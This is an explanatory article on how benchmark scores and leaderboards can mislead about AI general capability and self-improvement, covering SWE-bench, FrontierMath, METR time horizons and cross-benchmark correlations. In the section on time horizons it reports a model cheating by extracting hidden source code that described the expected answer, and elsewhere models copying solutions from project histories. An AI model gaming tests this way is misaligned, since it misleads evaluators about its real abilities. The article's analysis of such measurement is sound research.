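# Why leaderboard scores on separate benchmarks may mislead about general capability and self-improvement

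## What a leaderboard reports and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their benchmark scores. People usually cite leaderboards as evidence that one system is better than another at a particular skill, such as mathematics or programming. Many people also infer that the top system is the most capable in general, or that a run of rising scores means AI has started to improve itself. Both conclusions go beyond what a leaderboard shows and require several steps of inference, some of which have much better support than others.

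### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can repair software. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark from the public records of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that the project had accepted, that fixed a reported problem, and that came with tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them, and released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified.

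One of the 500 tasks involves SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. A user had reported that the function kernS, which turns a line of text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1). The system under test receives that report and the whole codebase from before the fix, and edits the code. A program then runs tests that the system never sees. One checks that kernS now returns the right expression for that input, and others check that features that worked before the edit still work. The system gets credit only if every test passes, so an edit that fixes the crash but breaks one of those features scores the same as no edit.

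The benchmark's score is the percentage of its 500 tasks that a model solves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 166 of them in August 2024, for a score of 33.2%. Fixing the SymPy bug adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's score.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it open files and run programs, testers use a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and time limits around a model during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from a research organisation that runs such tests, describes one harness. The model takes one action at a time and sees the result. It has a command line, file-editing tools and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It works in a sealed container with no network, from which Epoch AI has deleted the project's later history because that history includes the human fix. In February 2026 Epoch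 AI upgraded the harness, the containers and the token limits and reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. The difference between harnesses can be much larger. For GPT-4 on an easier 300-task subset, OpenAI found public results of 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one. A score therefore describes a model together with a harness, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model.

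The official SWE-bench leaderboard deals with this in its default view, which compares models run in the same small harness. A rank still doesn't show how far apart two systems are. If the 500 tasks were a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, a score of 33.2% would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and systems a point apart could swap places by chance.

A composite index is one number computed from a system's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that combining scores this way works because scores on different benchmarks correlate highly, even across subjects that seem to have little in common.

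### Why leaderboards exist

Critics of benchmarks have made some of the best arguments for them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recount that before a US government programme introduced a shared face recognition test in 1993, few groups had tried their algorithms on a common set of images, and nobody could make an informed comparison. In speech recognition and machine translation, shared data and a neutral scorer let researchers test an idea every hour, when they had previously got results about twice a year. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues more generally that a benchmark's test set is fixed, is the same for everyone and costs little to run again, whereas human review is expensive, subjective and impossible to automate.

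Private impressions are even weaker evidence. An engineer who is impressed by a new model after an afternoon's use has tested it on tasks nobody wrote down, while knowing whose model it was. Other people can at least inspect a benchmark for faults. OpenAI screened some of the original SWE-bench tasks and removed 68.3% of those it screened, using a standard it thought was probably too strict. It could do this only because the tasks were public.

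### General capability and self-improvement

General capability means how well a system performs across many kinds of task, including kinds that nobody built or tuned it for. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, have a compact way of writing down how this differs from a benchmark score. Let $f_M(t)$ be the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $Q$ be a probability distribution over the whole range of tasks. The model's generality is its expected performance:

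$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

A benchmark reports a summary $F$ of performance on a fixed subset $S$ of those tasks:

$$E_S(M) = F\big((f_M(t))_{t \in S}\big)$$

In their example, an engineer building a robot that plays sports fixes $S$ as handball and badminton, and gets a robot that excels at both and fails at polo. $S$ can stand in for $Q$ only if its tasks are roughly a fair sample of $Q$ and the developer has not tuned the system to $S$ in particular. Dhar and colleagues think it is enough to specify a diverse and representative sample at the time of the test. That is difficult, because nobody has written down $Q$ for everything people might want from an AI system, and a different $Q$ can produce a different ranking.

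In self-improvement, an AI system proposes and keeps changes to itself or its successors, for example to its prompts, its harness or the numerical weights learned in training. The improver is the part that proposes the changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate two claims that people tend to confuse when a score rises. A product claim is that the final system is better than the one it started from. A process claim is that gains accumulate over rounds, that they recur when someone reruns the whole procedure, or that the improver itself has got better.

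Suppose a system rewrites its own harness fifty times, keeps each version that solves more tasks, and climbs from 20% to 40%. If the gain holds up on fresh tasks, the system has become better at solving them. But it may not have become better at improving itself, since fifty tries could produce the same gain even if its skill at rewriting the harness never changed. A system that solves more tasks also isn't necessarily better at making improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that today's best agent may not be the one that produces the strongest descendants. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that a direct test of whether an evolved agent was a better improver than the original was inconclusive after three runs each.

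An ordinary leaderboard is even weaker evidence about how a new model was improved, because it does not record who or what improved it. The gains may have come from the work of several hundred human engineers.

### The chain of inference

The whole argument from a leaderboard to self-improvement runs as follows, with SWE-bench Verified as the example.

1. The system's edit to SymPy passes the hidden tests. This is a task result, and it is about as close to plain observation as the argument ever gets.
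2. The system solves a third of the 500 tasks with a stated harness. That is its benchmark score.
3. It ranks above its rivals, or gains points on a composite index.
4. It is more capable in general, on tasks outside the benchmarks too.
5. AI systems are getting better at making better AI systems.

Ranking systems requires only calculation from recorded results, if the tests are sound. A claim about general capability needs evidence that the tasks represent broader capability. A claim about self-improvement needs observations of the improvement process, which a table of finished systems does not contain.

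Some published work does make these inferences. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that advances on SWE-bench "represent steps towards LMs that are more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues quote that line as an example of reading too much into a benchmark result. OpenAI was more careful when it adopted SWE-bench Verified as one of several measures of how far a model can act autonomously, warning that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of the risk from autonomy. Epoch AI is similarly cautious about inferring self-improvement. It argues that a comprehensive suite of benchmarks on AI research would be a leading indicator, but that the research that matters most happens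 inside companies, where outsiders see little of it.

### Narrow, fragmented and static

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, objects to this way of judging progress. He writes that benchmarks are narrow, so a system can excel on one dataset and fail catastrophically on similar tasks. They are also fragmented. Each new domain gets its own test suites, with little understanding of how the suites relate or how much a new one adds. Finally, they are static, measuring a system at one moment, whereas he sees progress toward general AI as self-improvement over time. He proposes placing all test batteries in a single mathematical space and defining a coefficient of self-improvement on it.

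The paper is a single-author theoretical preprint that analyses no data, so these complaints are premises rather than findings. Some are stronger than others. The complaint about narrowness relies on a serious argument by Chollet. The complaint about fragmentation needs restating, because Epoch AI's correlations show that many benchmarks are closely related, although Epoch AI has no settled explanation of why. The complaint that leaderboards are static also needs restating, because a leaderboard that keeps its old entries does show change over time. The complaint looks right if it means that a leaderboard cannot show how the change came about.

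### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

The charge of narrowness rests on construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers or users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The benchmark's validity therefore depends on how well correct answers to these problems indicate multi-step reasoning. Chollet says test makers should be able to state what the test assumes, what abilities a good result would demonstrate, and how well the test predicts them.

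It follows that the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium problems in Python projects on its own. As evidence about software engineering as a whole it would be a good deal weaker. (Epoch AI, which published their report, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", so even the modest reading needs care.)

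Articles that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% presented any such evidence, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Raji and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Researchers treated these as tests of general vision and general language understanding. Raji and colleagues compare them to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Taken literally, the comparison would also rule out polling, yet a poll of a thousand voters can estimate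 an election result if the sample is good.

Raji and colleagues' stronger argument is that benchmarks sample poorly. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Neither method produces a representative sample, and such methods remain common. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling from a defined space of tasks. Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks would not help, and that benchmarks should keep to concrete, well-scoped tasks. Better sampling might help more than they allow, but only if benchmark designers first define the population of tasks they are sampling from.

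Chollet's objection applies even to a well-sampled benchmark, as long as developers know the tasks in advance. Skill at chess is a sign of wider ability in a person, because people have to learn chess using faculties that also serve other purposes. A machine's developers, however, can raise its skill with built-in knowledge or training data without improving its ability to handle new situations. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a dense enough set of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table would master any video game, but that skill would not transfer to anything else.

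On this account, intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a score means little unless we know how much built-in knowledge and practice went into it. Testing on more tasks does not solve this problem if developers can prepare for those too. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the system's public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

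He grants that skill is the right thing to measure when one only wants the task done. Someone who needs bugs fixed has no reason to care how the model learned to fix them. He also judged in 2019 that deep learning systems could generalise only locally, to new examples of a task they already knew. That judgement has held up less well than the distinction behind it. Epoch AI reports that AI systems have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, which developers seem unlikely to have trained them on. On one of its programming benchmarks, they do nearly as well in languages with little training data as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure how far this extends, particularly to tasks whose results are hard to check.

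## How one benchmark's score departs from the ability it is named after

Even when a benchmark's tasks require the ability it is named after, other factors raise or lower the score. The selection of tasks may happen to suit one system, the tests may reject good answers, or the model may have been trained on the answers. Researchers have measured most of these effects, and several are larger than the score gaps between adjacent systems on a leaderboard.

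### The choice of tasks

A benchmark contains only a few of the tasks that its makers could have chosen. If they had drawn them at random from a large pool, the likely error would be easy to calculate. For a system that would solve a share $p$ of the whole pool, the standard error of its score on $n$ tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks and $p$ = 0.5, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 60%. For a system that scores 80% on the same 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points.

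Two systems are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because an easy selection helps both. Only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose system A solves 62 of 100 tasks, system B solves 60, and their results differ on 20. Then A alone solved 11 tasks and B alone solved 9. If the systems were equally good, each of those 20 tasks would be a coin toss, and 20 tosses produce a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. Even if the systems differed on only two tasks and A solved both, equally good systems would produce a split that uneven half the time. So a two-point lead on 100 tasks does not by itself show that A is better, however much the results overlap. If the systems differed on a fifth of the tasks, a two-point lead would need about 1,900 tasks to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the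 same lead would be about one standard error.

The true error in a benchmark score is probably larger than a calculation that assumes independent random samples would give, since benchmark makers rarely sample at random and many tasks resemble each other. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model that knows Django well gains on many tasks at once. Someone who cares only about those 500 tasks can ignore sampling error and consider only variation from run to run. The review by Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers leave readers to estimate the error themselves. The top entry on a long leaderboard also tends to have benefited from luck, and the same problem arises when a self-improving system picks the best of many noisy scores.

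### Faulty tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

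The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. One task involves a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. For example, a SymPy task describes one missing solution to an equation, but its tests cover the fixes for three separate bug reports.

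The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. A strong model kept failing those tasks, so faulty ones are likely to be more common among them. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so a better model had little room left to score higher.

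OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks built in much the same way, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

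Some of these faults raise scores. An incomplete fix passes when the tests barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose such weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose them for 4.1%.

The top score on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests could explain about 69 of those passes. On the rest, the model either guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, unless the engineers were too strict about what counts as broken. None of these explanations makes 80.3% a good estimate of how often the model can do the work the tasks describe.

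FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, also contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

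When the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Correcting such errors should raise scores, most of all for the models that can solve the most problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after a correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same, though it is a marketing company's blog post and so not strong evidence. If that is right, the errors had made every model look weaker but had little effect on the rankings.

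### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to it because its tasks come from public projects, whose fixes and release notes are also on the web.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

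OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they remembered. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including the line numbers.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how many points that added. OpenAI says that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, without reporting how much more likely or how many tasks each model remembered. Its published results therefore don't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development.

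A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), gives a rough measure of how much memorization raises scores on two older sets of short programming problems. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar. Some of that gap may not come from memorization, since problems that appear often on the web may also be easier. Ganhotra's main complaint is that OpenAI published the results of both its audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

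### The harness

Scores still vary widely between harnesses, as GPT-4's early scores did, even though the software has matured. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected nine entries from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well systems carry out jobs through a computer's command line. All nine used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores ran from 58.0%, for Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, to 79.8%, with margins of error under three points.

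A harness affects a score partly through how it handles failed commands and how much of the model's earlier work it lets the model see. Developers may also have trained a model to expect certain tools, so a harness that suits one model can lower another's score, and subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for this. Gorinova and colleagues all work at Tessl, which has built its own harness, so they have some interest in saying that harnesses matter, but the scores come from a public leaderboard. A better reason for caution is that a harness maker can tune its product to Terminal-Bench, so some of the 21.8-point spread might disappear on other work.

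Tests of the same model on the same benchmark often differ in several ways at once. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, 32% in OpenAI's own test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the difference may have come from OpenAI using a more powerful harness or more computing time, or from the problems used, since OpenAI tested on 180 and Epoch AI on 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and couldn't say how much each of these mattered.

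The harness's effect on a score matters to anyone comparing models, though not to someone buying the model and harness together. The gap between scores from different harnesses can be even wider, as it was when two harnesses ran the same model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

### The scoring rule

Benchmark makers also have to decide how to turn hundreds of results into one number. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks in which a system must make existing software run faster. Two of them, GSO and SWE-fficiency, had public results for the same eight systems, but their leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

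GSO counts the tasks on which a system's code is correct and at least as fast as a human expert's solution. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. For each task $i$ it divides the system's speed-up by the expert's to get a ratio $r_i$, and then takes a harmonic mean over the $N$ tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A harmonic mean gives low values heavy weight. Suppose a system equals the expert on 497 of the benchmark's 498 tasks and has the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last one. That task adds 1,000 to the denominator, while each of the others adds 1, so the score falls from 1 to 0.33. GSO's rule would give the same system 99.8%. In practice, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each of the eight systems' scores.

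Chen and colleagues then capped the weight of a bad result on any one task at twice that of a task on which the system equals the expert. Six of the eight ranks changed. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, although the systems' code was the same. Users who fear rare disasters might reasonably prefer the original rule, while those who want typical performance might prefer the capped one. The rule doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the leaderboards, however. When the researchers scored both benchmarks in GSO's way, the leaderboards still disagreed on 6 of the 28 pairs of systems, because the tasks and the systems' results on them were different.

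They also found that the expert solutions were an unreliable standard. They ran each solution three times on each of four types of machine. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 solutions met the benchmark's own requirement for a real speed-up in every run. The median change in running time was 0.03%, far smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a system could match or miss the standard by chance.

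### Time horizons and cheating

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In its simplest form the curve is

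$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Even within the test, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

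The choice of tasks seems to have had a limited effect on time horizons. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a changed set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve where the data required it. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

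Time horizons also depend on how testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

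| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated assumes something about what it would have done honestly. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved the tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes rewards a skill the tasks were not meant to test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that determine a horizon of this length, which is why the upper limit is more than a year. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement. It relied on the long-run trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was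 not far beyond its rivals.

Cheating is a separate problem from contamination, since a model can look up an answer during the test even if it never saw that answer in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

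### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. The few remaining failures then have a large effect on how systems compare, and a growing share of those failures are on faulty tasks. The hardest part of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, two of which are public. Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, so one more solution adds 2.4 points to a model's score. METR's test also had too few long tasks to measure strong models well, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

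Replacing old tasks takes time and money. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker where the work called for judgement. A time horizon measured on the old tasks could not have revealed that weakness, because those tasks needed answers that a program could check.

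The host of an Epoch AI podcast said most benchmarks last a matter of months. Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking, gave the exception of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that appeared at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years. He also argued that a saturated benchmark is still useful. If systems solve every task as soon as it comes out, people learn that AI can do that kind of task, which they may not have known. A near-perfect score on sound tasks does help anyone who needs those tasks done, but it can't show which of two near-perfect systems is better.

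### Why rankings have often survived

Many of these problems suggest that a benchmark should become useless once developers have used it long enough. Statistical theory gives another reason to expect this, because each time developers adjust a model in response to its score, they may be fitting it to chance features of the test.

If developers fix $k$ models in advance and then test them all on $n$ items, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If they choose each new model based on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10,000 items and 100 models, ignoring constants, that is about 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second. A contestant can produce the larger error without learning anything about the questions, by submitting random answers many times, keeping the sets that happen to score above average, and combining them by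 majority vote to get a higher score.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Research groups had been reusing the old test images for most of a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, which Recht and colleagues attributed to the new images being a little harder, not to overfitting from reuse. If reuse had caused the drop, the gains of later models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, the gains were slightly larger, and the order of the models stayed almost the same.

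Contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provide similar evidence. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, but their scores on a hidden part decide the final result. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

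This is good evidence that scores don't lose their meaning just because many people have used the same test. It also supports trusting a ranking more than the exact percentages, and the reported effect of the FrontierMath correction is consistent with that.

Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle that rankings hold up when a test is reused applies only partly to current language models. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, while many of today's benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, so chance alone can reorder systems with close scores. ImageNet researchers also trained and tested on separate sets of images, and Kaggle hid the answers that decided the result. Developers of language models train on huge collections of web text that may include the test's answers, and some models will have learned more of those answers than others. This can change the ranking in a way that honest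 reuse of a hidden test does not. Some language models may also be able to search the test environment for the answer key, which an image classifier can't do.

Recht and colleagues collected their new ImageNet photographs from the same website as the old ones and sorted them into the same 1,000 categories. They therefore showed that a lead on ImageNet predicts a lead on more images of the same kind, but not that the leading system would also do better at a different kind of task.

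## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A language model that leads on one benchmark usually does well on other kinds of task too. For example, models that do well on graduate-level science questions also tend to do well at repairing software and at competition mathematics, although these tasks look unrelated and different people wrote them. This agreement is the strongest argument for taking leaderboards seriously. Broken tests, leaked answers and unsuitable harnesses affect each benchmark differently, so on their own they should make rankings disagree. If the rankings mostly agree, they probably reflect something real about the models.

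It is less clear what makes the scores rise together. Models might all have one underlying ability to different degrees, or newer and larger models might be better at every task because their developers worked on all of them.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If model $i$ scores $x_i$ on one benchmark and $y_i$ on another, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all models, the coefficient is

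$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A model adds to the numerator if it is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on only one. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Researchers often use a rank correlation instead, which applies the same formula to the models' positions in each ranking, so it doesn't matter if ten points are much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another.

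Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, including only those that shared at least five models with each of the others. The median correlation was 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a benchmark's subject made only a modest difference to which models did well on it.

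If scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 between two benchmarks would mean that, for two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on the first benchmark also scores higher on the second about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.79, it would be about 80%. That is a lot of agreement across a whole leaderboard, but it is less helpful for choosing between two models with similar scores.

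Other samples give similar values. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which scores on twelve tests had a mean correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. Zhu's own data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. They cover twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and all 66 pairs were positively correlated. One company ran every test in a single harness, so differences between harnesses can't have affected the comparison.

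### Reducing many scores to a few dimensions

Sixty-six correlations are hard to take in at once, and principal component analysis is a way of condensing them. It has three steps.

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
2. Give each benchmark $j$ a weight $w_j$ and compute the weighted sum $c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$ for every model, where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score. Choose the weights, with squares that add up to 1, that make $c_i$ differ as much as possible between models. The result is the first component.
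3. Look for the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If all $p$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$ with each other, the first component would weight them equally, and its share would be

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the formula gives the first component 81% of the variance, close to the 79.4% Zhu measured. If the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would be about 8%. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. A correlation of 0.5 gives the first component 60% of the variance with five benchmarks but only 51% with forty.

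In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied the method to the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance. The weights he lists are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath, so the component is close to a plain average of the scores.

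Burnham's figure of half is well below Zhu's 79.4%, and one likely reason is the choice of benchmarks. Burnham included tests of video understanding and of operating a computer by looking at its screen, whereas Zhu left out the only candidate benchmark that used images. Burnham's table of scores also had gaps, which he filled with estimates from the five most similar entries. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to find out. Zhu avoided the problem by using only configurations with complete scores, but this discarded most of the leaderboard.

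A component describes all the variation in the scores, including chance errors and the peculiarities of each benchmark. Factor analysis tries to separate those from what the benchmarks share. With a single factor, the model for benchmark $j$ is

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $f$ is an unobserved factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything specific to that benchmark. If the factor has a variance of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst looks for loadings whose products match the observed correlations. If no set of loadings fits, perhaps because the coding benchmarks correlate with each other more strongly than the products allow, the analyst adds another factor.

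A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. The idea comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists still argue about whether a general factor causes test scores or only summarizes them.

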